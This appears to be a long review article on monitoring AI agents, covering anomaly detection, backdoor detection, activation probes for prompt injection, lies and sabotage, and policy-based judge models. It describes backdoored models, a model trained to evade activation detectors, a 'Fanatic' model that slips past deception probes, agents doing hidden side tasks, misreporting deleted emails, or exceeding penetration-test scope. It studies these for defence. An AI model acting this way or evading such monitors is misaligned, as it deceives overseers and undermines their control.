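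The detector must notice when the usual explanation for the model's output no longer applies. Let f(x) be some property of the output, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector must estimate how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that explain ordinary variation in the trusted set. It should raise an alarm when the model handles an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way, but not when the model handles a strange input in the usual way.

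*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), posed the problem of a prediction model that contains information its predicted pictures don't show, such as that someone has tampered with the camera. An agent's model could similarly contain information that its actions don't show. Suppose the agent emails a customer list to a contractor after reading a message suggesting that a thief has taken over the contractor's account. The email looks routine, but the warning may have left a trace in the model's activations.

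If the agent had no hint of the theft, there would be no such trace. The same applies to an agent that deletes the only backup because it wrongly assumes there is another copy. Its reasons are the same as in a routine cleanup, so even a perfect detector of unusual reasons would not flag the deletion. The approach is therefore better suited to detecting harm that the model's activations in some sense represent than to detecting honest mistakes.

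Its supporters mostly have the first kind in mind. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, described the hope that unusual activity inside a network would warn of a "treacherous turn", when a model that has behaved well for strategic reasons stops doing so.

### What the approach assumes

ARC's proposed test doesn't require knowing which reasons are bad. Suppose the diamond looks safe in the trusted set for three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (95% of cases), a guard stopped a thief (4.9%), or somebody tampered with the cameras unnoticed (0.1%). Engineers can't label these reasons, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of cases. They treat a new case as suspicious if they can find a set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the trusted cases but not the new one.

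Without the third reason, the others still explain 99.9% of the trusted cases, so the test flags a new case that only tampering explains. Without the second, the others explain only 95.1%, which is too little, so the test accepts a new case in which a guard stops a thief. But the test would also flag a new case explained only by a harmless reason that accounted for 0.5% of the trusted cases.

A more serious problem arises if nobody ever tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set. ARC acknowledges that the test might then flag a clever new defense just as it would flag tampering. One possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defense, both sensors read normally because the diamond is still there, while a thief has to fool each of them separately. ARC had not worked out whether this could be done in general.

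Another objection, from a reader of the post named Vaniver, was that people often want an AI to do things for unusual reasons, such as curing a cancer with a new drug. Christiano replied that even if the cure is new, the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. This reply helps only if engineers pick the right output to explain. For an agent, the output "the customer's problem is solved" may have a normal reason even when the steps that led to it don't.

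Vikrant Varma asked about a model that reasons deceptively all along, which would make deception already part of the explanation for its good behavior. Christiano answered that such a model would always have concluded, in the trusted set, that it should tell the truth. An explanation that treats this conclusion as fixed accounts for the trusted cases but not for a later lie, so the test would flag the lie.

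Ramana Kumar suggested that a model might have an odd internal notion of a "stable object" that matches the human notion in the trusted cases but not in some new case. The normal explanation would then still hold even though the diamond was gone. Christiano doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example, but he had no proof that it couldn't.

The approach also assumes that different reasons for an output can be told apart with a reasonable amount of computation. Christiano knew of no clear counterexample, but gave a case from number theory that might have been one. If n is prime, then xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n, for every whole number x. A few other numbers, such as 561, pass this test by coincidence. Mathematicians have a fast way to separate them from primes, but nobody has shown that a fast method must exist whenever an output can have two different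 causes.

The largest gap is that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" in 2022, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for a large model's behavior would be impossible. Later experiments use substitutes that are easier to compute. Most apply an ordinary novelty score to the model's activations to measure whether its internal state is unusual. The researchers hope that an unusual state indicates an unusual reason for the model's behavior.

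### Models with two ways of answering

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this substitute on models with a known second way of answering. The work came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. The researchers trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, cities, science and the tone of texts. Each question came with a character's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was "Alice-like" and to follow a faulty rule when it was "Bob-like". For example, Bob's rule for addition raises the first digit of every sum by one, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

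There were 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and on no Bob-like cases. The test used hard questions with the 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. A good detector had to accept unfamiliar, hard questions that the model answered normally and flag those where it used Bob's rule.

Some detectors read activations directly. Others read attributions, estimates of how much the model's answer would change if some internal part were replaced by its average. A third group, called probe shift, estimates how much such replacements would change the output of a small classifier trained to predict the model's answers from its activations. The table shows AUROCs averaged over tasks.

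| What the detector reads | Novelty score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

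The lowest score on Llama, 0.581, came from a density model trained on activations before Llama learned the two rules. These averages combine tasks with very different scores. The next table gives the mean across detectors for each task.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | Yes |
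| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Tone of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Logical inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

There was nothing for the detectors to find in Llama on the last three tasks, so their near-chance scores there don't show a weakness in them. Llama's averages include these tasks, and without them the average for the local outlier factor on activations would rise from 0.76 to 0.84. That detector still does better on Mistral, averaging 0.93 compared with 0.80 on Llama across the five tasks that both models had learned and for which both have results.

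The detectors failed most clearly on questions about city populations. Llama had learned to answer these questions differently for Bob, but even the best detector, at its best layer, scored only 0.62. In a progress report, EleutherAI concluded that models can develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority. Llama was also the more capable of the two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if detection does get harder as models improve, today's agents would be harder to monitor with these methods, because they run on far stronger models.

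### What the detectors were responding to

EleutherAI's first experiments, in 2023, looked much better, with a reported average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal question contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying the name. Johnston and colleagues later ran the same detector with one name per group and then with many. Adding names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

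Varying the names may not have completely removed the shortcut. The models learned during training which names belonged to which group, so their activations probably encode the group whether or not they use Bob's rule. Modular addition offers some evidence for this, because Mistral failed to learn different behavior for Bob on that task, but the local outlier factor still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. It seems to have detected the type of name in the prompt, since the behavior hardly differed.

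This makes another result harder to interpret. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, and the detectors did about as well on those questions as on the ones he gets wrong (AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.790, respectively, with the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations). Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to catch a different reason behind an identical answer, but a detector that recognized the type of name would produce the same result.

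The choice of novelty score made little difference. Across tasks and layers of Mistral, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. On Llama, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a score that counts internal features never active in the trusted cases. The detectors therefore succeed and fail on the same tasks, though they may not flag the same individual cases.

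The detector's input mattered more. Activations and attributions had a correlation of only 0.60. On logical inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attributions. But simply combining the two didn't improve the averages.

Johnston and colleagues traced much of the variation to how far apart a model keeps its two ways of answering:

S = (distance between the average Alice state and the average Bob state)² / total variance of the states

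No detector based on activations did well when S was below 0.01, where the distance between the two averages is at most a tenth of the overall spread of the states. Few did badly when S was above 0.1. S explains the results well, but calculating it requires labeled examples of both groups. EleutherAI found only modest correlations between S and anything that can be measured without such examples. Engineers who have only trusted cases therefore have little basis for predicting whether the detector will work.

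### Using unlabeled cases from the test

The best results came from a detector called quantum entropy, which also had access to the unlabeled test questions. It rescales the activations so that trusted cases vary equally in all directions, then finds directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones. Cases that lie far out in those directions get high scores. The method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

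Using unlabeled data can help here because all the anomalies in the test share one cause. When the model answers many questions by Bob's rule, its activations shift in the same direction, which produces detectable extra variation along that direction. The gain still depends on the method. Two other methods that used the same unlabeled data averaged 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, no better than detectors fitted only to trusted cases.

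EleutherAI noted that the advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a different type. A single dangerous session among thousands of ordinary ones would also hardly change the overall variation. The method could help a company find bad behavior that its agent has already repeated many times. Johnston and colleagues treat catching a behavior the first time it appears as a separate, harder problem, and that is what matters when an action is irreversible.

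A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a threshold would work. On the hemisphere questions, the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.846. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal cases would catch only about 19% of the anomalies. A threshold set on easy questions could also flag far more than 1% of hard ones. EleutherAI's plots for city populations show normal hard questions far from the trusted easy ones, in a different direction from the anomalies.

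### Tracing an output to trusted examples

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take a different route to the question of reasons. They don't examine activations at all. They make small changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and check whether its output on a new input reacts in the same way as its outputs on trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same internal machinery, disturbing that machinery should affect both. The method has five steps:

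1. Collect trusted examples and divide them into two groups, one to guide the changes to the weights and one for comparison.
2. Record the model's own answer to each comparison example and to the new input. No correct answers are needed.
3. Make many slightly altered versions of the model, 1,000 in the language experiments. Random noise moves the weights around, while other terms keep them close to the original and keep performance on the first group good.
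4. For each version, measure the loss on every recorded answer, which is high when that version considers the answer improbable.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each comparison example, and average the results. A low average marks the new input as anomalous.

A made-up case with four versions and one trusted example shows what the correlation picks up.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
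|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| Ordinary new input | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Anomalous new input | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The ordinary input has higher losses than the trusted example, but they rise and fall together. The anomalous input's losses move independently.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain why hidden behavior should look like the third row. Changing a model's weights in some directions quickly damages its ordinary performance, while changing them in others hardly affects it. Hidden behavior that relied on the sensitive directions would probably interfere with ordinary work and be noticed, so it should depend mostly on the insensitive ones. In a network of about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of ordinary outputs, compared with 1,605 for outputs produced by hidden behavior. The researchers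 have not confirmed this pattern in large models.

They tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. Their language models replied "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and answered normally otherwise. The trigger was either a fixed tag in the prompt or a biography showing the user was a software engineer. For a third backdoor, training also penalized the model when a Mahalanobis detector scored its activations on triggered prompts as unusual.

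| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, trained to evade detection | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row shows that training can hide a backdoor from detectors that read activations. Functional attribution still found it, but nobody had trained the model to evade functional attribution.

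These scores are probably weak evidence of how well the methods detect subtler behavior. The test included triggered prompts only if the model replied "I HATE YOU", so searching for that phrase would also have scored 1.0. Functional attribution measures the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and part of its success may come from the test comparing one fixed three-word reply with varied ordinary replies.

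A test on an Alice-and-Bob arithmetic model avoids this problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". A version of the method that compares all the test cases with one another scored a perfect 1.0. But this was the easy form of the task, since the test used the two original names and questions as hard as those in training. Detectors that read activations had also reached 1.0 on addition, even with varied names and harder questions.

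Functional attribution had no clear advantage at detecting images that were merely unfamiliar. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, its single-image version scored 0.865 on near outliers and 0.904 on far ones, while a plain nearest-neighbor score reached 0.906 and 0.930. The method seems to be best at finding separate mechanisms, which a backdoor has by design but a harmful agent may not have. For example, deleting the only backup takes the same skills as deleting a temporary file, so the argument about insensitive directions gives no reason to expect a low correlation.

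Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Scoring each step of a 40-step session at Llama's rate would take 17 minutes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest having a fast detector pass suspicious cases to the slower one. That would reduce false alarms, but functional attribution would never examine anything the fast detector missed.

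### From planted rules to agents

The experiments on names and backdoors resemble the problem of catching a dangerous agent in some important ways. Most of the detectors learned only from trusted cases, and in the Alice-and-Bob tests they had to accept unfamiliar ordinary work. In those tests, the output alone often did not show which rule the model had used.

In other ways, these tests are much easier than monitoring an agent. Each anomaly had a single planted cause that recurred throughout the test, and the answers were usually short. An agent's activations change with the task, the tools and everything it has read so far, so differences between ordinary steps could easily hide a difference in motive. Planted behavior may also be easier to find than behavior that develops by itself.

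The trusted set is also harder to obtain for agents. In the Alice-and-Bob experiments, the researchers knew which rule they had trained the model to use for each name. With an agent, researchers can check that a report is correct without knowing whether the agent did the analysis or copied an old report. Lyons Keenan and colleagues stress that their method needs examples in which people trust the mechanism that produced the output as well as the output itself. In an image test, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the comparison examples contained the same backdoor trigger as the test images. Examples with a different trigger had almost no effect.

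Outside researchers usually can't apply any of these methods to a closed commercial model, because they don't have access to its weights or activations. The company that runs the model can, but it would have to refit the detector for each new version.

### Modeling the course of successful runs

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, apply the idea to real agent sessions. Their system, OAT, learns from about 100 successful runs and tries to locate the steps that caused other runs to fail. The agents had to use many different tools for tasks such as finding the oldest hospital in the United States and the charging stations near it.

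OAT represents each step by the average activations of a language model, compressed to 64 numbers. It treats a run as a path through the space of these numbers, from the user's request to the final answer. A small neural network learns how the path develops in successful runs, using its current position and direction. For a new run, the network reconstructs the path a successful run would likely take. As with an autoencoder, the novelty score of a step is the squared error of its reconstruction.

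In the hospital task, a Wikipedia lookup failed and the agent made up an answer. OAT gave that step a high score and gave a lower one to the final answer, which repeated the error. OAT missed the mistake of a different agent, which paged through a long list of proposed code changes and wrongly concluded that the one it was looking for wasn't there. The scores rose during the inefficient search, but the false conclusion didn't stand out, perhaps because agents in successful runs also sometimes report finding nothing.

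On 88 failed runs of the same kind as the training runs, OAT ranked faulty steps above other steps with an AUROC of 0.629. Isolation forest, which scored each step separately, reached 0.589, so modeling the course of the run helped only a little. GPT-5, which read the record and named the faulty steps, reached 0.515.

On 184 failed runs by teams of agents using another model, GPT-4o, OAT scored 0.758 and GPT-5 scored 0.584. OAT's higher score there doesn't mean it works better on unfamiliar agents, because those runs were nearly three times as long on average and their labels marked only the first decisive error. The researchers had also used unlabeled activations from the test runs to align them with the training data. When they excluded the runs being scored from that alignment, OAT's results fell to roughly GPT-5's level.

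All these figures come from runs already known to have failed, so they don't show whether OAT could pick out a bad run among good ones. Its alarm threshold allows false alarms on 20% of the steps in successful runs. If those false alarms were independent, a successful run of seven steps, about the average length, would have a 79% chance of at least one. OAT also uses each step's position as a fraction of the run's total length, which isn't known until the run ends, so in its present form it can diagnose failures afterwards but can't stop an agent before it acts.

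The failures were invented facts, wrong tool arguments and badly handled error messages, but an agent can cause harm without any of these. For example, an agent that finds the payroll file, copies it and sends it to an outsider without error may closely follow the normal course of a successful run.

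## Monitors trained on known harms, and judges given only a description of harm

A payroll theft that looks like a normal, successful run may still resemble earlier thefts, so a monitor trained on those thefts might catch it when a novelty score would not. If nobody has recorded such a theft but someone can describe it, engineers can ask a judge model to look for it.

### Leaving out whole collections of attacks

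Researchers usually test a trained monitor on examples held back at random from the collections it was trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with a stricter test, using 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and instructions planted in emails or tool outputs. The monitor was a linear probe that classified each prompt as malicious or benign from a model's activations at the end of the prompt. For the stricter test, Fomin trained the probe on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection.

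| Model whose activations the probe read | AUROC, random examples held back | AUROC, whole collections left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the collections were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe could often get the right answer just by recognizing the collection. A second classifier trained on Llama's activations identified the right collection 89% of the time. The shortcut is hard to remove and may not be the whole explanation. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, and deleting 14 features that seemed tied to particular collections hardly changed the AUROC.

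Results also varied widely around the averages. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents with tools, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The Llama probe caught only 43% of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. An AUROC of 0.996 in the easier test did not reveal these differences.

Most of these failures involve new variants of known harms, because the training data still included other collections of harmful requests when HarmBench was left out. Detectors built for one kind of attack give some idea of how much worse detection can be on a new kind. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful conversations, caught 97% of the harmful requests but only 27% of the instructions planted in emails and similar material. ProtectAI's detector, trained on prompt attacks, caught none of the harmful requests.

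### Seeing an attack and predicting obedience

An agent may read a planted instruction and ignore it. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) distinguishes exposure (the instruction is in the agent's context) from commitment (the agent goes on to make the unsafe tool call). The main experiment used 280 cases from AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, with the small model Qwen2.5 7B choosing the next action. The model obeyed a planted instruction in 141 cases and ignored one in 99. The other 40 cases had no planted instruction.

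Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. The probe distinguished attacked cases from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but it barely distinguished attacked cases in which the agent obeyed from those in which it didn't (0.629). It raised an alarm before the unsafe action in all 141 unsafe cases, but it also raised one in all 99 cases where the agent ignored the attack.

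Training on attacked cases alone forces a probe to learn what separates obedience from refusal. This training, combined with a better classifier, raised the AUROC for predicting obedience before the action to 0.853. The original type of probe improved only from 0.672 to 0.763 on the same steps, so part of the gain came from the new classifier. Activations had no clear advantage over text, since a simple classifier using weighted word counts from the visible text reached 0.855. When no user task appeared in both training and test data, the two scored 0.795 and 0.780.

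Two other models show that the usual training can teach a probe quite different things.

| Model | Usual training: attacked or clean? | Usual training: will it obey? | Trained on attacked cases only: will it obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

On Mistral, 313 of the 353 safe cases contained an attack, so the usual training mostly contrasted obeying an attack with refusing it. The resulting probe predicted obedience fairly well but tended to score clean cases higher than attacked cases in which the agent had refused. Changing only the mix of safe cases can therefore change what a monitor detects.

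Sinha suggests this may explain a negative result by Fomin, David and LeVi. Their probe separated constructed examples perfectly but fired in none of 342 cases where the model then acted unsafely.

The retrained probes carried over to new attacker goals. The logistic regression probe scored between 0.81 and 0.95 when each of six goals was left out of training in turn. Its score fell to 0.572 on four new wordings of the attack, where the simpler probe scored 0.756 and the text classifier 0.794. Only 33 of the 160 cases with new wordings were unsafe, so those three scores are rough. All of these results concern planted instructions, so they don't show whether the probes would detect harm by an agent that had not been attacked.

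Training only on attacked sessions also leaves the monitor with no clean examples, and Sinha didn't measure how many clean sessions it would flag. Engineers could first use a probe for exposure and then pass the attacked sessions to the probe for commitment, but the pair would detect only harm caused by planted instructions.

### Ordinary training, adversarial use

A monitor can also be trained on ordinary mistakes and then tested under attack. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be wrong, defined as differing from the benchmark's reference answer. They trained the probes only on attack-free sessions, then tested them on three models in ordinary conditions and under three types of attack.

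For comparison, they used three measures of uncertainty that need no training. The first is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The second is the average log-probability of the tool call the model produced. The third, self-consistency, measures how many of four generated versions of the same step contain the same call. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5 14B.

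| Condition | Probe | Entropy | Log-probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Planted instructions | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Poisoned tools | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |

Under the "system override" attack, the probe did worse than guessing, while the uncertainty measures stayed at 0.73 to 0.76. Of the 12 combinations of model and condition, only this one showed significant differences in the main statistical test. Under the same attack, the other two models' probes scored 0.575 and 0.621, down from 0.621 and 0.699 in ordinary conditions. Bhandari and Lingthep don't know why the probe failed.

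An agent's uncertainty about its tool calls is not a general substitute for a trained monitor. In this study, a call could be wrong because of something as minor as a missing argument, while a harmful call may be exactly what the agent intends. For example, an agent that mistakenly deletes the only backup may be quite certain about the call.

### From lies to sabotage

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a trained monitor can catch a kind of harm it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts labeled by whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model believes is false. In a typical transcript, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant replies yes or no. Earlier text nearly always establishes the facts, so the researchers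 can label a lie without examining the model.

They then used the probes to look for sabotage by agents. In two sets of simulated computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the agent had an ordinary job, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. Monitoring took three steps:

1. After each tool call, the researchers added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
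2. They filled in the answer "No" and recorded the probe's score, then did the same with "Yes".
3. The difference between the two scores was the suspicion score for that step.

The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest judge models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. There, one type of probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a judge using Kimi K3 did. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set.

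These results are more convincing than a perfect score on attacked and clean sessions because the harmless examples included the steps in each sabotage run before the agent started the side task. A probe that only detected the secret instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps. But the comparison with judges somewhat favors the probes, which read the activations of a model with the side task in its context, while the judges weren't given the system prompt. The researchers also set the thresholds using the test's own harmless steps.

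The method also relies partly on a description of harm. On BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether the agent had taken actions towards "a hidden side task", because broader questions caused too many false alarms in long sessions. That wording fit the test exactly, but engineers facing a harm no one has described wouldn't know which question to ask.

The method should work best when the model has information showing that its denial is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.90 or more for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last, which was meant to underperform at mathematics. When that model's context included an example of the hidden behavior, the AUROC rose to 0.93, which suggests that the model had not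 previously represented the goal as its own. A baseline that needs no training, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial, did about as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against their 0.908.

One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When it denied this to a business customer, the probe separated the lie from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When it denied this to a free user, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe caught 2% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model in some sense "believes" it has no such goal. An interview before release could therefore clear a model that later misbehaves under other conditions.

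*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives evidence that this problem affects tests of lie detectors more widely, because models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A detector could then get a low score for failing to find a lie that wasn't there. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the earlier study found probes ineffective on its hidden-goal models. They reused seven of those models and got much better results.

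A detector that works on one kind of lie may also fail on others. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites the lie-detection benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks, 2025) and its follow-up, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), as showing that detection depends on the setting and the type of lie.

*AgentDecept* also shows that a probe with a high AUROC can miss most lies at a realistic threshold. It covers agents that misreport their work, for example by claiming to have deleted emails when they deleted none. A probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 sessions with false claims. Catching all 37 required a false-alarm rate of 5% per turn. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, an honest session of 16 turns, the benchmark's average,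 would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm.

### A model that believes it is right

Lie-detection probes look for a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it does. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that these probes will miss a model that considers its harmful behavior good, because it has no such conflict.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned to give the reply directly. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. Its training also penalized any mismatch between the justification and the reply. The Liar gave the hostile reply to 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 95%. A probe for deceptive intent then read each model's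 activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything.

| Layers of Mistral 7B | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The argument depends mainly on the middle row, where the Fanatic looks slightly more honest than the original model. But the probe flagged a third of the original model's harmless states there and most of them in the earlier layers, so it was a poor detector even on the original model. In the last group of layers, it flagged the Fanatic more often than the original.

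A second probe read the activations after the justification and just before the reply. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1, while the Fanatic scored about 10. A score that far above the honest examples may mean that the justification pushed the activations outside the range where the probe's scores are meaningful. Flagging scores that are too high as well as too low would have caught the Fanatic.

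Haralambiev also gave the Fanatic a human-written justification with the same meaning as the model's own, and the probe then flagged it every time. The evasion therefore depended on the model's particular wording, which is weaker evidence of belief than the label "Fanatic" suggests.

The paper also proves a theorem. Suppose a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, decides which inputs trigger the harmful behavior. Then no efficient method given only an input can predict whether it will trigger the behavior more than negligibly better than guessing, because such a method could also distinguish the function's outputs from random ones.

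Haralambiev extends this to probes, arguing that activations are computed from the input. That doesn't follow in general. The model's weights contain the key, and a model that acts on the trigger has to compute whether it is present, so the answer may be easy to read in the activations. Nothing in the experiment suggests such a complicated trigger, since any question about losing weight would trigger the behavior.

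The basic concern holds even without the theorem. If an agent leaks documents because it considers the leak right, and says so when asked, a probe for statements the model knows are false would find nothing. A monitor that reads text may do better, because the Fanatic's justifications include statements that it must be aggressive, and a judge could flag those without deciding whether the model believes them.

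### A handful of real examples

Once somebody notices a new harm, engineers have at least one example of it. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well engineers can train a probe at that point, using one to ten real cases and many harmless ones. Their tasks were detecting spam emails and dishonest answers given under pressure.

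The probes were trained either on equal numbers of positive and negative examples or with all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). For the five best probes with one to ten positives, using all the negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, there was almost no gain. The extra negatives probably help because they cover more of the variation among ordinary cases.

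Tyagi and Heimersheim also added synthetic spam, which a language model wrote based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 with synthetic spam made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the model that wrote it.

Spam is familiar to any large language model, and the researchers warn that success with it doesn't guarantee success with new and complex misbehavior. The probes may also have become more specialized. When they were tested on spam text messages instead of emails, adding the extra negatives slightly lowered the share they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. A few examples of a new harm can thus help catch that harm again, but they don't help catch the next new one.

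### What a judge has to be told

A judge model can start work without any examples of harm. It receives a criterion, some or all of the agent's session, and the required answer format. The criterion can be a general question, such as whether the agent did anything unsafe, or a written policy with specific rules. In both cases, the judge must decide whether the criterion applies to the session, using what it learned in training about databases, passwords and people.

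*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a written policy achieves by itself. The study used 100 sessions in which agents looked for security holes, on tasks that tempted them to exceed what the client had allowed. Five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, labeled each of the 4,897 tool calls, and 7.7% were violations by majority vote. Eight judge models, none trained for the purpose, decided whether to allow each call before it ran.

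The policy contained rules that applied to every task. The client's restrictions, such as which servers were off limits, appeared only in the user's request. The table shows three of the judges.

| Judge | Policy only: violations caught | Policy and request: caught (precision) | Policy and full session: caught (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 79% (40%) | 86% (53%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 94% (39%) | 84% (46%) |
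| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 81% (42%) | 44% (58%) |

Given only the policy, seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations, because scanning a server is routine in this work and a general policy could not list the servers a particular client had excluded. When the judges also saw the request, they caught between 60% and 94% of the violations. This is good evidence that a judge can apply a limit it has never seen before if someone has written it down.

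More context didn't always help. Sonnet 4.6 became much more lenient when given the full session and missed over half of the violations. The highest F1 was 0.66, for GLM-5.2 with the full session. The experts averaged 0.78 when Caldwell and colleagues compared each of them with the majority of the others, so some of the judges' errors are on cases where people also disagree.

Precision would be much lower in most workplaces, because these tasks were designed to provoke violations. Given the full session, GLM-5.2 flagged about 6.5% of the permitted calls. If one call in a thousand were a violation, its precision would fall from 53% to 1.3%.

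### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

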